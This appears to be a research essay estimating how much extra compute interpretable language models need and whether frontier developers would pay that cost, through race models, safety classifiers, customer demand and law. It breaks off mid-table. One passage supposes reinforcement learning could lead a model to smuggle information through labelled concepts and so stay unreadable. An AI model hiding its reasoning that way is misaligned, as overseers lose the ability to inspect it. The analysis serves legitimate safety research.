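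*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of readable networks. Before each MLP layer, a bottleneck rewrites the layer's input as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Storing such a dictionary for every layer would take too much memory, so the chip computes each feature's direction from its index number when needed. The MLP layer receives only the selected features, without a remainder term, but the attention layers have no bottleneck. On several tests, the features were at least as useful as those a sparse autoencoder finds in a dense model.

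Mack and colleagues trained readable models of two sizes on 20 billion tokens and found how many tokens a dense model of the same size needed to reach nearly the same loss.

| Model size | Tokens for readable model | Tokens for dense model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 203 million parameters | 20 billion | 2.13 billion | 9.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 20 billion | 3.0 billion | 6.7 |

The larger readable model takes an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as its dense counterpart. This ratio is lower than the smaller model's, but the comparisons at both sizes are biased toward showing a shrinking penalty. The small readable model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, by which point extra text helps little, so its ratio is inflated. The large dense model was trained on only about 2 tokens per parameter. A smaller dense model could probably have reached the same loss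 with less compute, so the true ratio at the larger size is probably higher than estimated. An IsoFLOP comparison would remove both biases.

Researchers have spent much less effort on training readable networks than on dense ones, so there should be easy improvements left. Gao and colleagues think, for example, that their method doesn't search efficiently for the best connections. The higher gains in the 2025 sparsity study show that tuning helps. But better training methods lower the multiplier over time, not necessarily with model size, and dense training keeps improving too.

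### Reasons to expect it to grow

Larger models learn more features, many of them rare. Theory suggests that the resources needed to compute each feature in its own neuron then grow relative to those needed with superposition, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of features. The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's SoLU models, which lost more performance at larger sizes without the extra LayerNorm and gained less readability at the largest size with it. This evidence suggests that the penalty grows with scale, but it comes from one design, and the early runs were preliminary.

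A fixed library of 33,732 labelled concepts may cover most of what a small model has learned but much less of what a frontier model has learned. A larger share of each prediction would then depend on discovered concepts or the remainder. So far, the share that runs through concepts has risen with compute, which is some evidence against this worry. But that share includes discovered concepts, so the labelled part could still be falling.

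A developer could enlarge the library as the model grows, but that would remove the saving from fixed overhead. The module's size grows with the number of concepts times the model's width, while the transformer's size grows with its depth times the square of its width. If the library grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the module's share of the network stays constant.

Even if every part of a network is simple, there may be too many parts to follow. The components of OpenAI's circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those of its circuit for nested brackets have 283. Components that Gao and colleagues left out of the simplified version of the bracket circuit have another 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without already knowing which task to look for. They expect the circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models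 to be extremely large, and think people may need AI systems to read them.

Nobody has measured how circuit size grows with the difficulty of a task across a series of models. OpenAI's 20 test tasks are all simple, so a larger model can have smaller circuits for them while its more advanced abilities remain unreadable. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

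Gao and colleagues also say that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They found that concepts in circuits for harder tasks were still spread over several neurons. They suggest that a little superposition among small groups of neurons may always be an advantage. Alternatively, their networks may be too narrow, since they have thousands of dimensions while sparse autoencoders have millions.

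If some skills have no simple description, a strictly readable network couldn't learn them at any size. Its loss would level off above the dense model's, and the compute multiplier would eventually become infinite. No experiment tests this directly, because existing readable networks are far too small for such skills. This argument is the most speculative of the four, but it would have the most serious consequences if correct.

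### The distance to frontier models

The largest comparisons between readable and dense language models at matched training compute, in Guide Labs' scaling study, stop near 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Anthropic compared SoLU models with up to 50 billion parameters, but matched them on size rather than compute. For frontier models, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOPs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that this total includes reinforcement learning, and a reply notes that the largest models may have used more.

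At 10²⁶ FLOPs, a frontier model uses about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest matched comparison and about 1,300 times as much as Steerling-8B. Over that range, small differences in how loss falls with compute can greatly change the penalty. Suppose a dense model's reducible loss is 1.0 nat at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and falls with compute C as C^(−0.15), reaching about 0.15 at 10²⁶. An interpretable model whose loss stays exactly 0.05 nats higher would need 1.4 times the compute to match the dense model at the start of that range and about 15 times at the end. If the two models instead started level, but the interpretable model's reducible loss fell as C^(−0.13), it would need about 7 times the compute at the end.

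The dense baseline may also change as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many training improvements help little, or even hurt, at small scale and become valuable only with more compute. In one example with invented numbers, a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense-MLP model at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If a readability constraint were incompatible with such an improvement, an experiment at 10²⁰ FLOPs would miss most of the penalty.

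This matters in practice because OpenAI's sparse networks and the parity models both use designs close to GPT-2, while frontier developers have since changed much more than the size of their models. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes many recent capability gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A readable version of GPT-2 that needs ten times the compute of ordinary GPT-2 could be much further behind a current model. The gap could also be smaller if a readable design has advantages that appear only at scale.

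### Nothing is known about reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, current frontier models go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as correct code or solved science problems. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. A gap in pretraining loss therefore can't show whether an interpretable network would learn as much from reinforcement learning as a dense one.

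No interpretable-by-design language model is publicly known to have gone through large-scale reinforcement learning or training as an agent. Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on extra mathematical text and code, and trained it to respond to steering, but those are much smaller changes. All the compute multipliers reported so far for interpretable models are for pretraining.

The penalty might be larger after reinforcement learning, for two reasons. The model has to generate many attempts at each problem, so a design that is slow to run is also slow to train. Agents also take many steps in a row, so small errors add up. If every step must go right and steps fail independently, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 200-step task about 13% of the time, while one that gets 98.5% right completes it about 5% of the time. The difference may be smaller in practice because real agents can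 often notice and correct mistakes. Reinforcement learning might also narrow the gap by concentrating a readable model's limited capacity on useful skills.

The model might not stay readable after reinforcement learning. This training rewards results, and a model could get better results by using a labelled concept to carry other information or by relying more on the remainder term. A weight-sparse network would keep its zeros if the developer kept enforcing them, but its circuits could grow. Researchers would have to measure readability again after this stage, as well as capability.

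### An experiment that would settle it

The missing evidence is a series of matched pairs of readable and dense models, trained over a wide range of budgets, in which the readable models stay equally readable. A good version would work like this:

1. Choose a readability target before training. For sparse networks, it could be a maximum circuit size on a fixed set of tasks, including some hard ones, with strict tests of whether the circuits are faithful. For concept modules, it could be a minimum share of predictions that labelled concepts explain with the remainder switched off.
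2. At each of six or more budgets, from 10¹⁸ FLOPs upwards, train several sizes of both designs and tune each design separately.
3. Vary the strength of the constraint at every budget, and use the results to estimate the lowest loss that a network can reach while meeting the target.
4. Fit the whole loss formula to both designs at once, report the compute multiplier at every budget, and use the largest pair to check the forecast.
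5. Give one or more of the larger pairs the same reinforcement learning, then measure capability and readability again.

The third step matters most because existing studies hold sparsity or the size of the concept library constant, and readability can change while either stays fixed. When OpenAI trained its sparse networks on more text, for example, readability usually changed even though sparsity did not.

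To forecast the multiplier at 10²⁶ FLOPs within a factor of two, starting from 3 × 10²⁰, researchers would need to know the difference between the two scaling exponents to within about 0.008. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOPs, a difference of that size changes the ratio of the two reducible losses by about 6%, which well-run experiments should be able to detect if they can also estimate the loss floor well. A slightly higher floor for the readable network would be harder to detect, because it has little effect until the dense model's loss gets close to its own floor.

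Compute limits the scale at which each design can be tested. A sparse network that matches a dense model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs would need 10²² to 10²³ FLOPs at OpenAI's reported multiplier, so the series of sparse models would have to stop early unless methods improve. Concept modules are much easier to test at scale, because training a matching dense model for Steerling-8B would take about as much compute as the original and would extend the range of matched comparisons about 250-fold.

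## What the penalty would cost a frontier developer

If an interpretable model needs ten times the compute of a dense one to perform as well, its developer can buy ten times as much compute, wait for training methods to improve, or release a weaker model than it could have. A developer could pay for a small compute multiplier, but none could afford a very large one, so in practice a developer that chose the interpretable design would fall behind.

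### From a multiplier to a delay

Waiting helps because the same capability takes less compute every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one set of methods, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. If a readable design needs *m* times the compute, a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to wait ln m / ln 6 years to match the dense model it could train today.

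The developer's lag behind its rivals is shorter than that. Frontier models gain 0.55 units a year on this scale, nearly twice the gain from better methods alone, largely because developers also keep using more compute. A readable model scores k ln m lower than a dense model trained at the same time with the same compute, so it matches the score rivals reached (k ln m)/0.55 years earlier.

The table gives both delays and the loss in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version of the same measure, kept up to date by the research group Epoch AI. Judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales, one unit of the original measure equals about 23 points on the index.

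| Compute multiplier | A design with roughly this penalty | Index points lost | Lag behind dense rivals | Wait on a fixed compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | TinyLlama converted to bilinear MLPs | 1 | 1 month | 2 months |
| 2 | SoLU without the extra LayerNorm | 3 | 2.5 months | 5 months |
| 10 | Parity bottleneck layers | 9 | 8 months | 15 months |
| 100 | Weight-sparse transformers, low estimate | 18 | 17 months | 2.6 years |
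| 1,000 | Weight-sparse transformers, high estimate | 27 | 2.1 years | 3.9 years |

These figures are rough, mainly because k is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1-fold to 50-fold, depending on which Llama generation they used. The wait for a tenfold penalty is 7 months if the gain is 50-fold, but a 1-fold gain means methods don't improve, so waiting never helps. Llama 3.1 gave by far the highest estimate, which Ho and colleagues distrust, and the two older generations gave fourfold and fivefold gains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold, which would lengthen the wait for a tenfold penalty to 25 months. It also puts the yearly improvement in computing per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Combined with sixfold progress in methods, that would shorten the wait from 15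 months to a little over 13 for a developer whose budget is fixed in dollars.

### Whether readable models would inherit the improvements

The conversion assumes that a readable network benefits from every improvement researchers make to dense ones. If it gets only half the benefit, its methods improve by √6, or 2.4 times, a year while dense methods improve sixfold. The delay caused by a tenfold penalty then doubles to 31 months. The penalty also keeps growing, so a twofold penalty becomes twelvefold after two years.

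Whether this happens depends on where the improvements come from. Gundlach and colleagues found that, at 2023 levels of compute, the change from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the efficiency gains they measured (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. A readable transformer already benefits from both, although its developer may have to find the best balance again. But if progress comes in a few large steps, a design without the next one could fall far behind.

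Some interpretable designs are more likely than others to miss the gains from a new architecture. A concept module could probably sit on top of whatever replaces the transformer. A tensor transformer excludes softmax attention and most other nonlinear parts, so it couldn't use a new architecture that depended on them. Developers could in principle make any set of weight matrices sparse, but weight-sparse networks need their own training recipe and gain little from chips and code designed for dense arithmetic.

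The benefit of new methods may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compare an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold progress over ten years with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs. A readable network with a thousandfold penalty performs like a dense one trained with a thousandth of the compute, so it might also benefit from new methods only as much as a much smaller model does. Ho and colleagues assume the rate of improvement is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

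Reasoning models are the largest recent test case. According to Ho and colleagues, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. These models rely on reinforcement learning, and nobody is publicly known to have applied it to a readable language model at scale. The delays in the table are therefore probably too short for most readable designs, unless researchers also find improvements that help only readable networks.

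### How close the leading models are

A delay of a few months would matter less if one developer were far ahead. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but as of June 2026 the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, had lasted only a little over three months.

By late 2026, the gaps were small. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Fable 5.1 at 166, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing first place. (Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive, which is why Fable 5.1 has two.) In November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are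 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A developer with a lead could use it to offset the penalty for interpretability and still be first. At the recent pace of progress, a one-year lead would offset a multiplier of about 26, a three-month lead about 2.3, and GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 about 1.7. OpenAI could safely have given up less than that, because a two-point lead is within the index's margin of error. Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5, for example, runs from 3 points below its score to 8 above.

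Competition from free models also limits the penalty a developer could accept. Epoch AI reported in spring 2026 that, since January, the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. A tenfold penalty would lower a model's score by about 9 points, so a developer that accepted it would be charging for a model no better than one its customers could get for free. With a hundredfold penalty, the developer's flagship at the end of 2026 would perform roughly like OpenAI's o3, from April 2025.

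A single score hides differences between kinds of work, though. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on mathematics but was 3 points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A developer with a particular strength might still have the best model for some customers despite a twofold penalty.

### Training once and serving every query

Serving a popular model can take more compute than training it. Processing a token for a user takes about a third as much compute as training on one, so serving overtakes training once the model has processed about three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on.

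The added cost of serving a readable model depends on how the developer makes up the lost capability. Training on more text leaves the model the same size, so serving costs the same, but the returns diminish. If the developer instead splits the extra compute optimally between model size and text, model size grows roughly as the square root of compute. A tenfold compute penalty then multiplies both the model's size and the cost of each query by about 3.2.

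Suppose, to take invented figures, that a dense model costs $1 billion to train and $3 billion to serve over its lifetime. Matching it with a readable model would add the following:

| Compute multiplier | Extra training cost | Extra serving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | $0.4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2 | $1 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 100 | $99 billion | $27 billion |

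Most of the extra cost comes from serving when the penalty is small and from training when it is large. Weight sparsity would cost more than the last row shows, because OpenAI's multiplier of 100 to 1,000 also applies to running the model. Even at 100, serving would cost an extra $297 billion. A concept module that added 3% to the arithmetic, as in Guide Labs' 8-billion-parameter model, would add $30 million to training and $90 million to serving, plus the cost of making up any lost capability.

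Developers could pass the serving cost on to customers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prices for Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If prices rose in line with the arithmetic, a tenfold penalty would raise them to about $25 and $126. It would be hard to persuade customers to pay that much. Even after Anthropic cut the price from that of the previous version, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 isn't worth paying for on many tasks. But Anthropic also offers a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price, so it evidently expects some customers to pay twice as much for the same answers if they get something else they value.

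### The argument that nobody would pay alone

In AI safety, the usual name for such a penalty is an alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra developer time, extra compute or loss of performance that can come from making sure an AI system is aligned (that it does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. That talk, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), discusses ways to reduce the tax, as an alternative to persuading developers to accept it.

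Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of capability, a development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. He proposed measuring the performance tax as the extra compute a model needs at inference to recover its original performance. If the model always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. An interpretable base model could incur all three taxes, since the developer has to design a new training method, run it for longer and perhaps still accept a weaker model.

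The argument that no frontier developer would accept this voluntarily has four premises:

1. Customers choose mainly on capability and price.
2. Rivals are close enough for customers to switch.
3. Everyone shares the safety benefit, including rivals that pay nothing.
4. The developer that adopts the constraint bears the whole cost.

If all four are true, a developer that accepts the performance penalty loses customers to one that doesn't, and it gets few benefits that it wouldn't also get if a rival accepted the penalty instead.

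Leike largely accepts the first two premises. He argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers who use a model through an API (a direct software connection) can easily switch to another. He thinks methods with a large performance tax would struggle even without competition, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and the developer loses revenue with every month of delay.

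But customers want more than capability in the narrow sense. Leike's own example is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, so that form of alignment had a strongly negative tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues more generally that such a tax is possible. InstructGPT is a less promising precedent for readability, because being able to trace how a network produced an answer doesn't in itself make the answer more helpful. If a readable design performed better at frontier scale, as single-neuron experts did in small models, developers would adopt it for that reason and the argument would not apply.

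The third premise is only partly true. A disaster caused by one company's model could hurt everybody, but it would probably hurt that company most, so the company has its own reason to prevent it. The fourth premise is true of compute but less so of research, because when one developer publishes a cheaper way to train readable networks, its rivals benefit too.

#### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of competition. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so adding a unit of safety hurts a team's chances as much as losing a unit of capability. The winner's AI is a success with probability *s* and a disaster otherwise.

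A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where *e* is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, the balance works out as follows:

1. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
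2. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and now faces an extra risk ε of disaster in that case. The expected loss is ε/n.
4. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that is more than 1.

With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race. The risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams in a two-team race choose full safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60%.

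Surprisingly, the risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With μ and e both at 1, this raises the risk from 50% to 67% for two teams. Frontier developers are much closer to this case than to the one without information, because they can test each other's released models and read public rankings. The leader's Δ is also tiny in late 2026, which is worrying because the formula then gives a safety level close to zero.

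Armstrong and colleagues intended the model as a simplification, and two of its assumptions matter a great deal here. The first is that there is a single race with one winner. In practice, developers release new systems every few months and several companies make money at once, so losing the lead does less harm than in the model. The second is that spending on safety makes AI safer. A developer can't be sure that a readable network is any safer, so it has less reason to spend on one than a team in the model has to spend on safety.

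Still, even in the worst of these examples, the teams choose some safety, because a disaster hurts whoever causes it. A developer might therefore give up some performance for interpretability even if its rivals do not. Competition limits how much it will give up, and that limit falls as rivals get closer. But interpretable design is hard to adopt in small amounts. If even the smallest useful step would reduce performance by more than the limit, the developer may not take it.

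#### Models that don't compete for customers

Leike points out that a developer could accept a much higher tax on AI systems that do alignment research, since those systems don't have to win customers. If this research would cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which might be affordable. He concludes that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable, as long as it doesn't grow with each generation.

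This reasoning suits methods that a developer can apply to a finished model, but a readable base model has to be trained first. At a tenfold penalty, training one as capable as the dense frontier model would take as much compute as ten frontier training runs, even if the developer then rarely used it. The exception therefore applies to readable models only if a much less capable one is good enough for the research.

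### Costs that developers have accepted

Developers do accept some costs for safety, and these give some idea of how much more they would accept. InstructGPT is an early example. Leike roughly guesses that it cost 5 to 20% as much to develop as GPT-3. The alignment work took about nine months, which OpenAI later cut to about three. But most of the development cost doesn't grow with the size of the model, as the cost of a compute multiplier does, and OpenAI got a more popular product in return.

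DALL·E 2 is a less encouraging case. OpenAI launched the image generator with cautious restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and became more widely used, although Leike notes that they differed in other ways too.

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations can apply for approval to use Claude Mythos 5.2 for beneficial work in those fields. Some users therefore get a less useful product, but the underlying model is as capable as Anthropic could make it. Anthropic can also lift the restriction for individual customers, which it couldn't do with a constraint built into the weights.

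The best-measured example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (February 2025), which introduced them, described the extra compute as moderate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts it at 23.7% and reports a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals of harmless requests. If a readable model's size grows as the square root of its training compute, a 23.7% increase in serving compute corresponds to a training compute multiplier of about 1.5.

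*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) says that the earlier system's overhead and refusals limited how practical it was to deploy. The replacement adds about 1% overhead, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.02, and it refused 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic first combined the separate checks on inputs and outputs into one classifier that evaluates both together, which worked better but needed 50% more compute. It then added an initial check that uses much less compute, so that the combined classifier runs only on suspicious conversations. Finally, it made the initial check a probe, which needs little compute because it uses activations the model has already computed.

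The classifiers' overhead is easier to accept than a readable base model's. They address a specific danger and add nothing to the cost of the training run, and Anthropic can change or remove them without retraining the model. A developer has to commit to a readable architecture before training begins, and if the penalty proves too high, it can remove the constraint only by training another model.

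Readable designs also have to be weighed against post-hoc methods such as this probe, which helped cut the compute needed for a dense model's safety measure by a factor of about 24. Earlier Anthropic research on such methods found that using a smaller Claude model as a filter added about 25% to the compute needed to run a larger one, while a method that reused the larger model's own computations added only one layer's worth. A probe can detect only what it has been trained to detect, but where that is enough, a developer can get the safety benefit for about 1% more compute without weakening the base model.

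## What could lead a developer to pay: customers, rules and proof of safety value

A frontier developer might accept the performance penalty of interpretable models if customers paid more for them, if the law required all its competitors to build them too, or if tests showed that they prevent failures that other methods miss.

### Customers

The commercial argument is that some buyers would accept a much less efficient model if they could fully understand it. In medicine, banking and infrastructure, mistakes do serious harm, and buyers want to trace and fix the cause. Black-box models could still do lower-stakes work, including tasks whose results are easy to check. On this view, completely interpretable models would support a multi-billion-dollar industry even if they needed ten times the compute.

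A tenfold compute penalty is plausibly acceptable in these markets because the models are small. Networks for medical imaging typically have 10 to 150 million parameters, so with the penalty they would be about as expensive to run as ordinary networks of 100 million to 1.5 billion. In the invented example of a frontier model that costs $1 billion to train and $3 billion to serve, the same penalty adds $15.5 billion. The case for paying is therefore much stronger for readable narrow models than for readable frontier models. A frontier developer could also profit from demand for narrow models by using a large dense model to work out how to do a task, then training a small readable model to do it.

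The clearest evidence of actual sales comes from credit scoring. The credit bureau Equifax sells NeuroDecision, a neural network with a monotonic constraint, so each input can push the score in only one direction. For example, more days in default can never improve an applicant's score. Equifax introduced NeuroDecision to customers in March 2018 (Equifax, 2018), and its *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring* describes the network's use in a later product, Equifax One Score.

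The constraint makes it easier to explain a refusal to an applicant. A standard method, Shapley values, divides the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score among the inputs. If the reference is the best possible score, no input to a monotonic model can have a positive share. Suppose the best score is 900 and the applicant gets 640. Missed payments might account for 150 of the missing points, high debt for 80 and a short credit history for 30, and the lender can report them in that order. In an unconstrained model, some shares could be positive, which makes the list harder to interpret.

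Equifax's *NeuroDecision Technology and xAI for Credit Risk Management* (2023) describes a test on three years of consumer loan data from the Spanish bank Sabadell, under the Bank of Spain's supervision. The constrained network's predictions were 2.0% better than those of logistic regression, the traditional method, while an unconstrained network's were 1.9% better. For XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the constraint reduced the improvement from 3.5% to 2.6%. The constraint also prevented some illogical results that Equifax found in an unconstrained model, such as better scores for spending more days in default.

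This is a real product with a small performance penalty, but it is weak evidence of demand for readable language models. Equifax's data consisted of meaningful variables, several of them almost linearly related to default. Rudin's argument that readable models can match black boxes is strongest for this kind of data. The constraint also controls only how inputs affect the score, so a single neuron can still mix several concepts.

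Guide Labs' Clarity is a closer test, because it runs on a language model with a concept module. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced its launch in June 2026 as an invitation-only research preview. The post invites companies to become partners but names no customers. In one demonstration, the model described a computer scientist as a man, and suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral. Plant and Guo say this makes them more confident in using the chatbot to support hiring, but a single rewritten answer is very weak grounds for that confidence.

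Companies that want explanations can also pay someone to study a model they already have. Goodfire, which mainly does this, announced a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Guide Labs raised $9.3 million in its seed round. This comparison is only a rough sign of where people expect demand to be, because the companies were at different stages of growth and investment is not the same as sales.

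Goodfire lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners. It reports that it identified a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by another company, Prima Mente. These partners evidently value interpretability, although Goodfire discloses that the Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology. But a buyer can want to understand a model without wanting one designed to be interpretable. Goodfire is also looking for partners interested in "custom, interpretable, frontier models", so it sees at least a possible market for them.

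### What the law requires

Some of the demand for explainable credit scores comes from the law. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A note in the circular adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

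The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but that did not repeal the statute behind it. Even at its strictest, the rule required lenders to give reasons for their decisions but did not require models with readable internals. The regulation's official interpretation lets a lender name the factors that counted against an applicant without describing how or why they did. A lender could therefore comply with a dense model if it could show that its post-hoc explanations were accurate.

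US bank regulators give developers even less reason to build readable language models. *Model Risk Management* (2026), joint guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other agencies, covers how banks should test and monitor their models. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and sets no enforceable standards for the models it does cover. The agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

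The European Union comes closer to requiring interpretability. Article 13 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Deployers are organisations that use the system, such as banks. The developer must also supply instructions. According to a European Commission summary, these should cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight.

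Article 13 does not specify the type or degree of transparency, and it refers to the system's output, not its weights, so a post-hoc explanation with good documentation might well be enough. Courts have not yet ruled on this because the duty does not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes an amendment, in force since July 2026, that postponed many of the high-risk rules. Article 13 will apply from December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment, and from August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

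Frontier language models fall mainly under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Their developers must provide technical documentation. If a model poses systemic risks, the developer must also test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. None of these provisions requires developers to train networks with readable internals.

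### The performance lost to a stricter rule

A stricter rule could require a model to base its decisions only on approved concepts. To estimate how much performance this would sacrifice, Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, built a model that decides who was at fault in a car accident. An insurer may consider whether a driver ran a red light, but not the driver's gender or nationality. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018 that classifies text but doesn't generate it, and adapted it as follows:

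1. An expert chose eight concepts, such as "the insured driver is liable" and "the other driver took no defensive action". Two contractors marked where these appeared in 2,000 accident statements.
2. The model turns each sentence of a new statement into a vector and compares it with the average vector of the marked examples for each concept.
3. The best match anywhere in the statement becomes that concept's score.
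4. The model weights the eight scores to choose between "not liable", "split liability" and "liable". The expert fixed the sign of each weight in advance, so signs that the insured driver was at fault can only count towards "liable". Training could change the size of a weight but not its sign.

Accuracy on the insurer's data fell from 68.7% for ordinary BERT to 60.8%. The three outcomes were equally common, so guessing would score 33.3%. The constraint therefore removed more than a fifth of the model's advantage over chance. On a public dataset of beer reviews, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 77.4%. The average drop was 7.3 percentage points.

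On the insurance data, about two-thirds of the loss in accuracy came from reading each sentence separately from the rest of the statement. A version that did this but learned its own concepts scored 63.3%, and using the approved concepts instead lowered accuracy by only another 2.5 points. Versions that read each sentence in context scored 69.0% with learned concepts, slightly above ordinary BERT, and 66.3% with approved ones. Reading in context therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by the version with approved concepts, but it made the stated concepts much less trustworthy. The version that read in context matched sentences to the right approved concept only 19.8% of the time, compared with 45.9% for the one that read them separately, and an inspection that checked only that the approved concepts were in place would have passed both.

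Kenny and Shah added the constraint to an already trained network. Their early attempts at training the whole system together did no better. The experiment shows that a legal restriction can reduce performance more than a general requirement for readability, but a drop in a small classifier's accuracy is weak evidence about a frontier model.

Kenny and Shah also tested the model with eight professional claims adjusters, each of whom judged four statements with its help and four without. With help, the adjusters took an average of 110 seconds per statement instead of 123, and their confidence rose from 6.4 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale. Five adjusters became faster and three slower. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but Kenny and Shah had grouped the adjusters by whether they became faster, so this is not evidence that the model helped.

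The adjusters made only one mistake in total, so the study could hardly have detected an improvement in accuracy. More importantly, it compared using the readable model with using no AI, and adjusters might have done just as well with ordinary BERT's more accurate predictions.

### When a rule binds every competitor

A legal requirement removes the advantage of being the only developer that refuses to pay. Suppose two developers each earn 10 units of profit from dense models. Switching to a readable model costs 2 units in extra compute, and a developer that switches alone also loses 3 units of sales to its rival. Each readable model reduces each developer's expected accident losses by 1.5 units. The table shows one developer's profit.

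| | Rival stays dense | Rival switches |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays dense | 10 | 14.5 |
| Developer switches | 6.5 | 11 |

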